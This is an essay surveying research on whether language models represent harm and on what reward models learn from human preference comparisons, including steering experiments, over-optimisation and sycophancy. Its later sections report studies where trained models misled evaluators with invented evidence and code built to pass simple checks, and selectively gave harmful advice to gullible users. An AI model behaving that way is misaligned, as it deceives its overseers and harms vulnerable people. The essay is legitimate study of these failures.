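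A second experiment tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". "Certainly" would usually signal compliance, but here it meant that the request was harmful. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it makes a model refuse harmless requests when the question is not added.

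This offers another possible explanation for Llama 2's refusal to say how to kill a Linux process. The model may have represented the request as harmless and refused anyway. The harmful requests that models accepted are more worrying, because the models complied even though their internal activity indicated harm. This is direct evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without acting on that representation.

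The finding shows that the models represent more than their own learned disapproval. It is harder to rule out that they represent only what other people disapprove of, because such experiments use requests that people and the developers' guidelines already call harmful. A network that had learned a long list of forbidden subjects, and stored it separately from the decision to refuse, would give much the same results.

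### Tone, topic and general badness

A direction made by subtraction captures everything that differs between two sets of text. Descriptions of harm are unpleasant and concentrated in certain subjects, so a direction meant to represent harm may partly represent unpleasantness or crime reporting.

The moral-foundations team checked for tone with a program that scores wording from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The loyalty scenes averaged +0.21, the authority scenes −0.19 and the convention scenes +0.01, so the five directions cannot all be one direction for negative wording. It is harder to rule out that the directions track topic instead of moral concern. The team also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into components, had a language model describe the text that activates each one, and had people check the descriptions. One care component in Llama-3.1-8B responds to graphic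 accounts of suffering, including rabbits eaten alive by maggots. But a component under authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", which don't involve the moral concern raised by defying a parent, and one under fairness responds to discussions of how strong a study's evidence is.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, addressed this problem more carefully. They looked for a pain direction in 25 open models from five families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their 200 core sentences covered five kinds of pain, such as injury, grief and humiliation, and five kinds of control: fear, other negative emotions (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements. In every model, including the base models, the direction separated pain from the controls on sentences that were not used to construct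 it. For naturally worded sentences, it ranked a pain sentence above a control at least 91% of the time.

Two further checks make that figure less impressive. The researchers repeated the procedure with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and averaged the numbers over each sentence. That reached 84% to 88%, so most of the separation doesn't require understanding what happens in the sentence. They also measured the overlap between the pain direction and the negative-emotion direction. The cosine similarity was only 0.21, but the original method subtracts the negative-emotion sentences, which lowers the overlap. When they built both directions against neutral text instead, the similarity rose to 0.77.

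Two findings still support part of the result. In all 25 models, sentences about injuries that the person doesn't feel scored below the pain sentences but above the other controls, so the direction follows felt pain more than damage to the body. Two sets of pain sentences written in very different styles also gave similar directions in the language models (a cosine similarity of 0.61) but much less similar ones in the word embeddings (0.14 to 0.30).

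Yet the pain direction is a poor guide to whether a user needs help. It rose when a user insulted the model or persistently rejected its work, and it fell when the user described their own suffering. Conversations with users who had a broken arm or a kidney stone gave the lowest readings of all 21 kinds, below casual chat. The directions for fear and negative emotion did rise in response to users' suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues read this as a sign that the pain direction concerns harm to the model, or at least to whoever is about to speak, though they allow that differences in content explain part of the gap. Even when a direction correctly picks out pain in example sentences, researchers can be wrong about whose pain it represents.

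*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a model can represent danger even when the user sounds cheerful. The researchers, at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the model's internal activity on those stories to build a direction for each emotion. Then they gave it a message from a user who feels great, has just taken 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, and wants help getting more. In a second version the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference between the versions, but in the later layers the "terrified" direction was markedly stronger for the larger dose. The direction could not have been following tone alone, because the user sounded just as happy in both versions and the model had to combine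 the drug with the amount.

Even so, the emotion directions varied mainly in pleasantness, and this dimension closely matched people's ratings of the same emotions (a correlation of 0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The result does suggest that much of what the model represents includes a broad distinction between good and bad, which could be confused with a moral one.

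Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested for that confusion with 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, each written in four versions with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and nearly as high for several larger open models. When asked to rate only grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to fund clean water projects.

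Closed models did not mix up morality and grammar in this way, but some mixed up morality and price. The researchers put an object in the background of each action, such as a watch worn by the nurse at the kidney donation, and asked the models what it was worth. GPT-5.4 nano's valuations correlated at 0.46 with how moral the action was.

The confusion was mostly one-way, with morality affecting Qwen's other ratings. Its moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.97) and did not vary with grammar. When the researchers reversed the moral direction in the network's activity, its ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. This is good evidence that the model uses its moral representation in ordinary answers. But the representation also influences answers unrelated to morality, so steering along it will change more than moral judgements.

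### What steering adds

In the moral-foundations study, researchers added each direction to the models' activity, at strengths of up to 20% of the activity's usual size, and had the models answer a questionnaire about moral priorities. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for the matching concern rose and fell in proportion to the strength. Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

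The result of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems, because small pushes on a smooth function usually produce proportional changes, and for each combination the team chose the layer with the largest effect in the expected direction. The effects were also modest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slopes imply that the strongest push moved answers by about 0.08 of a point on a five-point scale before post-training and 0.28 after it. In the Qwen models, post-training reduced the effect of steering by a factor of two to four.

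Steering gives better evidence about what a direction means when it also changes answers to questions that weren't used to choose that direction. The team steered the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, based on another theory of values. Psychologists would predict, for example, that benevolence rises and conformity falls, and about 76% of the changes matched such predictions. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as expected. All of these measures are questionnaire answers, which are very different from advice to a worried patient and even more different from the behavioural tests that researchers use for moral reasoning.

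Tagliabue and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by making a model choose between two buttons. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which they had first trained to stop denying that it has internal states. One button would delete the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other flipped a switch connected to nothing. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos. It did so 13% of the time when steered with a random direction of the same size, and 75% of the time with the pain direction. When the alternative was deleting the user's spam folder, it deleted the photos 94% of the time.

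Steering the model along the pain direction drew its answers towards the harmful option whatever the question was. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. To pick out the harmful option so reliably, the network must still have been distinguishing it from the harmless one, so the experiment is better evidence that the model represents harm than that steering gave it a preference for harm.

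The same study shows that steering can greatly exaggerate the pain direction's effect in ordinary use. The direction is active without steering when users insult or dismiss the model, but in 140 such conversations the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices. At half the usual steering strength, most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the usual strength, they depended on which button came first.

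Sofroniew and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing steering with the model's normal behaviour. They had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into ratings like those of chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Without steering, some emotion directions, such as "blissful", were more active on the activities Claude preferred, and others, such as "hostile", were more active on the ones it avoided. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's unsteered activity and Claude's preferences predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85).

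That agreement makes it likely that the directions play some part in Claude's ordinary stated preferences, which a steering result alone could not show. The reason for the preference is still unknown. Claude might avoid fraud because it harms the victims, or because people write about fraud with hostility and disgust.

### Harmful, or called harmful

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe for "true" might instead detect "true and believed by most Westerners". Better training data may never rule this out, because the two properties pick out the same sentences in any set of settled facts. Similarly, a probe for harm might detect whether people call an act harmful. In most text the two properties occur together, and the experiments with requests, emotions and moral scenes would give much the same results for either.

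The convention scenes in the moral-foundations study partly separate harm from disapproval, because a breach of manners can draw disapproval without hurting anybody. None of these experiments includes a harm that everyone approves of. A study could add such cases by varying harm and disapproval independently, as Cho and colleagues did with morality and grammar.

| | People condemn it | People approve of it |
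|---|---|---|
| It hurts somebody | Poisoning a well | A popular tonic that slowly makes people ill |
| It hurts nobody | Whistling after dark | Sharing bread |

Past societies approved of many harmful practices, such as bloodletting, but later writers condemned them, and current models are trained on that later writing. Researchers would do better to invent a society, as Andreas invented an encyclopedia. They could write several thousand documents from a country whose people praise a tonic and despise whistlers. None of the documents would describe the tonic as dangerous, but parish registers, letters and shop accounts would show that the households that buy it fall ill some months later. The researchers would then train a base model on these documents.

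The researchers would also need to build separate directions for harm and disapproval from ordinary text. They could use accounts of accidents and diseases, which involve harm that nobody is blamed for, and of scandals over dress or etiquette, where people are blamed though nobody was harmed. They could then measure the model's activity along both directions as it processes new sentences about the tonic and the whistling.

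The last step would be to change the facts but not the opinions. A second model would learn from the same documents, except that the registers would show the tonic's buyers in good health. A user would then ask each model whether to give the tonic to a child. If the harm direction is stronger in the first model, and only that model advises against the tonic, then it represents harm that nobody has named and uses that representation in its advice. If the harm direction and the advice match the praise in both models, they have learned what people call harmful. If the harm direction matches the registers but the advice matches the praise, the first model represents the harm but recommends the tonic anyway.

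A negative result would need careful interpretation, because a small model might fail to connect a purchase in one document with an illness in another. The researchers could check for this by asking a neutral question, such as which households were ill that winter and what they had bought. They could also repeat the experiment after training the models on the choices of raters who share the country's opinions. The approval view predicts that this training would move the advice towards the praise but leave the reading for harm unchanged.

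## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

The approval view treats a reward model as a record of what raters like, but that record is incomplete because each comparison stores only which of two answers a rater picked. The model also contains material that didn't come from the raters, because developers build it from a language model already trained on text.

### What a comparison leaves out

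Suppose people ask a chatbot how to lose weight, and raters choose between two answers. Answer A recommends a two-day fast, and answer B recommends smaller meals. Each rater always correctly chooses the answer that is better for them. The fast works slightly better for 60% of the raters, so they choose A. The other 40% have a condition that makes fasting dangerous, so they choose B.

The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices best when it predicts that A wins 60% of the time, which gives a gap of

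rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in A's favour. The severity of the harm appears nowhere in the calculation. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each person in the majority and 50 points less to each person in the minority, B is better by 19.4 points on average. If A costs the minority only 1 point, A is better by 0.2. The choices are identical in both cases, so the scores are too. They would also be identical if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time on a whim.

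Reinforcement learning can then turn a split vote into nearly uniform advice. If a model starts out giving the two answers equally often, it ends up recommending the fast in 98% of its responses when the KL penalty is weak (β = 0.1).

Developers can try to estimate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this by measuring how far raters agree, and reports a gain of 3.0 percentage points on a standard test of reward models. The method also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But it would not help the people who can't fast, because raters split 60 to 40 on that question and the method would treat the preference as weak.

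### Votes from people in different situations

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the raters' health in the diet example. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who depend on the grants.

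Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule, if it has unlimited data and every pair of answers comes up equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes against each of the other answers. To see what this does, add answer C, a vague reply with no plan in it. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C. The minority puts B first, and the result depends on where it puts A:

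| Answer | Borda count if the minority ranks A second | Borda count if the minority ranks A last |
|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 80% | 60% |
| B (smaller meals) | 70% | 70% |
| C (vague reply) | 0% | 20% |

A wins in the first case and B in the second, so we can learn something from a third answer about how bad A is for the minority. The measure is crude, because the minority would rank A last whether it caused a headache or a coma, as long as it was worse than a vague reply. The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the data.

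The table also shows why raters might lie. A minority whose true second choice is A can make B win by ranking A below C. In the right-hand column, A beats each rival by 60 to 40 and still loses overall. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of Borda count, although here it happens to protect the people A would hurt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because the same choices can be compatible with opposite rankings, as in the diet example. They also showed that if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking does match the average benefit. The serious errors arise when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. But ignoring how strongly people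 feel can also prevent a few people with extreme preferences from having a great deal of influence.

Anthropic published a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Developers often combine the halves without labelling them, so the criterion the raters used becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained on the harmlessness half did so for only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%.

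They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other scores badly. The best version cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the predicted scores form several separate peaks, which suits a question on which raters split into distinct groups. These methods can show developers that people disagree about an answer, but the comparisons still don't show who would be hurt or how badly.

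### How far raters agree, with each other and with themselves

InstructGPT's reward models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models matched the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time (Ouyang et al., 2022).

This is better than it sounds, because with that much disagreement even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual rater at most about 84% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from haste or oversight. In the earlier summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that OpenAI researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. But good summaries are probably easier to agree on than good moral advice.

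Accuracy on real human choices has not risen much since then. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that one of their strongest reward models matched 70.6% of choices in a collection of real preferences, while older open models matched 59% to 64%. One of those older models scored 95.0% on RewardBench, then the usual test of reward models, but only 62.4% on the real choices. In *DualEval* (2026), excluding ties, a company's private reward model picked the answer people preferred on 74.2% of general requests, and a public one did so on 59.6%. Flat accuracy doesn't prove that reward models have stopped improving, because both answers to a request are now usually decent, which makes people's choices harder to predict.

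People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, or 58.6% when the original preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found something similar in larger datasets. In one, the typical rater gave clearly conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts.

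Random inconsistency tends to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but lasting differences in what people want do not. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on requests that reflected different tastes, and the best one picked the right answer from the candidates only 49.27% of the time. A reward model's score therefore roughly tracks average approval, which may differ from that of the person asking.

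### Values that come from the starting model

Many questions also rarely come up in comparisons. Few raters ever choose between an answer that values freedom and an otherwise identical answer that values love, but a reward model has to score both. Christian and colleagues investigated where such scores come from in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

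The method grew out of an earlier study, in which reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

To test this, Christian and colleagues used 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from psychologists' lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers freedom, success and ability, and communion, which covers love, family and friendship. For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences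 were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations). On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based one included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words such as love therefore do well with both, and the models differ in emphasis.

Gemma-based models rated words about care higher as the best thing, and lower as the worst thing, than the other family did. This reversal matters because a reward model that simply gave certain words high scores would rate them highly on both questions. That may be what happened with words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, where the difference between the families ran the same way for both questions, so those results are weak evidence about values.

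Christian and colleagues also found the split between agency and communion in the language models themselves. It appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the words, in both the base and post-trained versions. They then calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, using the link between rewards and probabilities that underlies direct preference optimisation. This reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 model pairings they tried, with models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

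Finally, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it then stopped narrowing before it closed. In runs with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and the source of the data mattered little. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma one, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

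These results come mostly from one-word answers, and the training runs used models of only 2 billion to 3 billion parameters. They still show that a reward model's scores reflect more than raters' approval. Where raters' choices give little information, the scores depend on what the starting model learned from text. This gives some support to the view that models learn values from text before any human feedback, and it means a reward model could score a caring answer highly in a situation no rater ever judged.

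This is little comfort, however, because nobody at either company is known to have decided that Llama should favour freedom or Gemma love, and neither emphasis is obviously better for the people who use the chatbots. Feedback also changed the scores, since the Llama and Gemma reward models grew more alike as they trained on the same choices. The approval view therefore remains plausible for the kinds of request that raters see often.

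### Which features earn a higher score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured what a reward model learns from data meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared a small open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 other features, including eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

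Before the training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The increase in score for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The comparisons therefore taught the reward model much of what they were meant to, but eloquence still raised the score about two-fifths as much as harmlessness did. GPT-4 Turbo labeled which texts were harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the reward model responds to harm or to whether a text sounds safe.

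The later version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, and 8% were pairs that the earlier version had got right. The raters may have chosen wrongly in some of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. It also rated the two answers equal in helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary.

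Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people on these pairs fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in tone had a statistically clear effect. When the rewording made the preferred text less positive or the rejected text more positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 12% or 13%. This weakness is small on ordinary text, but it could matter more during reinforcement learning, which favors whatever raises the score, including a cheerful tone that is easy to add.

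### What happens when training pushes hard on the score

If training optimises a reward model's score for long enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this effect, called over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

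The gold score first rose and then fell. Its course depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the curve was

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The peak comes at d = α / 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best result would come from choosing among about 1,400 answers, and choosing among more would make things worse. For reinforcement learning the curve was d × (α − β × log d). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores.

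Random error alone would not produce such a fall in quality. If a reward model's score were true quality plus normally distributed noise, the top-scoring answer would owe part of its score to luck, but higher scores would still mean better answers on average. For quality to fall, the errors have to grow among the unusual answers that optimisation finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward model need not produce a fall, for instance if it overrates every answer by the same amount.

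Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

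where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The reasoning is that comparisons identify good answers only among those they cover, and the best of M random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M increases. When K is small, the limit on drift holds the model back. Once K exceeds about log M, the data have nothing more to offer, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

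Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Under the pure formula, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the improvement. For the smallest reward models, the experiments could not distinguish this rule from growth in proportion to log M, but they clearly ruled out growth as fast as √M. The same slow growth appeared when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which is not true of real text, so the formula's close fit to the experimental results is stronger evidence for it than the proof.

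Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore helps only a little. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods.

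Rubrics can also be over-optimised. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score that training was optimising rose to 72%.

Gao's and Aouad's experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. The curves measure how far a reward model departs from the gold model it learned from, and they would look the same if the gold model scored flattery above good advice. A reward model that matched the gold model perfectly would remove the fall in the gold score, but it would also reproduce all of the gold model's mistakes.

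## Where approval and people's needs come apart

A reward model could match its raters' judgments perfectly and still favour answers that are bad for the people who receive them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot at one in the morning to help write a furious message to their sister. They may choose the angriest of three drafts and enjoy reading it, then regret sending it a few days later and lose a close relationship over it. No single training signal measures whether a person chooses an answer, likes it, endorses it later and benefits from it.

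### What a thumbs-up measures

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several possible targets for AI systems. A system could follow people's instructions, their intentions, or the preferences their choices reveal. It could follow their informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they had the facts and reasoned well. It could also follow moral values or serve people's interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it. Revealed preferences are the easiest to collect, but people often choose things that harm them. Serving people's interests avoids that problem but requires someone to decide what is good for them.

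*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, questions whether preferences should be what AI is aligned to. People often form a preference on the spot from their reasons and values, and a record of their choice doesn't include those reasons. They propose that an assistant should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. We judge doctors roughly this way, since a good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever the patient likes best.

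| Signal | What it measures most directly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A paid rater's comparison | Which answer the rater chooses | The situation of the person who asked |
| A thumbs-up | Whether the user liked the answer at that moment | Everything that happens afterwards, and users who don't press the button |
| Return visits | What people choose to do again | Whether they return out of habit or because it helped |
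| A rating some weeks later | What people endorse in hindsight | Harm they never notice or never trace to the advice |
| Later health, debts or friendships | Part of what benefits people | Which answer, if any, made the difference |

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a response, but not that it helped them. Even if they still approve of it years later, it may not have been good for them, because advice can change the standard by which people judge it. For example, if a chatbot persuades a user that their sister was to blame for a quarrel, the user may stay grateful for the message that ended the relationship, even if they would have been better off reconciling.

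### Where agreement comes from

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, and that human feedback did not increase or remove this tendency. A year later the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy.

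*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) makes the best-known case for blaming human feedback for sycophancy. The researchers tested five AI assistants, which praised a poem more if the user claimed to have written it and often abandoned correct answers when the user objected. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also increased that chance. Raters and reward models usually preferred true answers to well-written sycophantic ones, but not always.

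Newer work suggests that these studies measured different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Much of this shift was priming, because merely mentioning B had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. We would also expect a good predictor of text to defer somewhat to professors, since they are usually right about their subjects.

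In another test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. The three base models with usable results mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model, even on questions where the two had been equally confident. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining text, while giving in to an objection comes from post-training.

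However, post-training includes demonstrations as well as human feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. On the test of social sycophancy, such as validating people who behaved badly, the base models scored between 41% and 53%. After training on demonstrations they scored between 74% and 84%, and preference training then changed the scores by at most 4 percentage points. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

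This is a problem for the simplest version of the approval view, but human raters' preferences may still be part of the cause. Other chatbots write many of the demonstrations that new models learn to imitate, including most of those for Tülu 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. If raters' choices had already made those chatbots agreeable, a new model could become agreeable by imitating them. Stages after preference training can matter too. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 93.5% during its final reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards in that stage came from a language model that judged general chat, which may have contributed to the rise by scoring agreeable answers higher.

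### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in three large collections of human comparisons by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

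| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes from the public | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

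The preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is warranted. The collections disagree in the last column, which matters more for people's needs. People voting on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, clearly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morality or relationships, while the Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain part of the difference, because Arena visitors pick a personal favourite, while raters in a study of values may judge more carefully.

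A weak preference can have a large effect on a trained model, as with the split vote on fasting. Excluding ties, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. If a reward model applied that preference to every request, training with the same weak KL penalty would raise the share of replies that agree from 50% to 97%. A good reward model would instead learn when agreement is warranted, but that is harder than learning to favor agreement in general, and few comparisons show the difference.

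### Training that makes errors harder to spot

The argument from rater error implies that models will learn to exploit their raters' mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and co-authors tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used human-feedback methods to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

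The trained models defended wrong interpretations with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple checks evaluators were likely to try. Nobody had asked the models to make their errors persuasive, but the evaluators were short of time, so an error that took ten minutes to find was less likely to lower the model's reward than one that took two. The experiment measured how reward changed behaviour, so it can't show whether the models aimed to deceive people or had only learned to sound thorough.

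In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and co-authors (2024) trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. Another language model played the users, some of whom were gullible and rewarded harmful answers. In one example, the trained model encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful answers, while behaving well with everyone else.

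Average ratings and spot checks would easily miss such a model. The result also complicates the persona view, because the training seems to have selected something more conditional than a character who indulges people, such as a manipulator who picks targets or a router that switches characters. A character who simply indulges people would probably have indulged the other 98% to some extent. The reliance on simulated users is a serious limitation, because the researchers decided how vulnerable people behave, and real users may not reveal their weaknesses so clearly.

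### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

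The update had included newer training data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In a comment reprinted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

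Like the new reward, the tests that OpenAI ran before the release did not measure sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but there was no test that could confirm it. OpenAI released the update because the users liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

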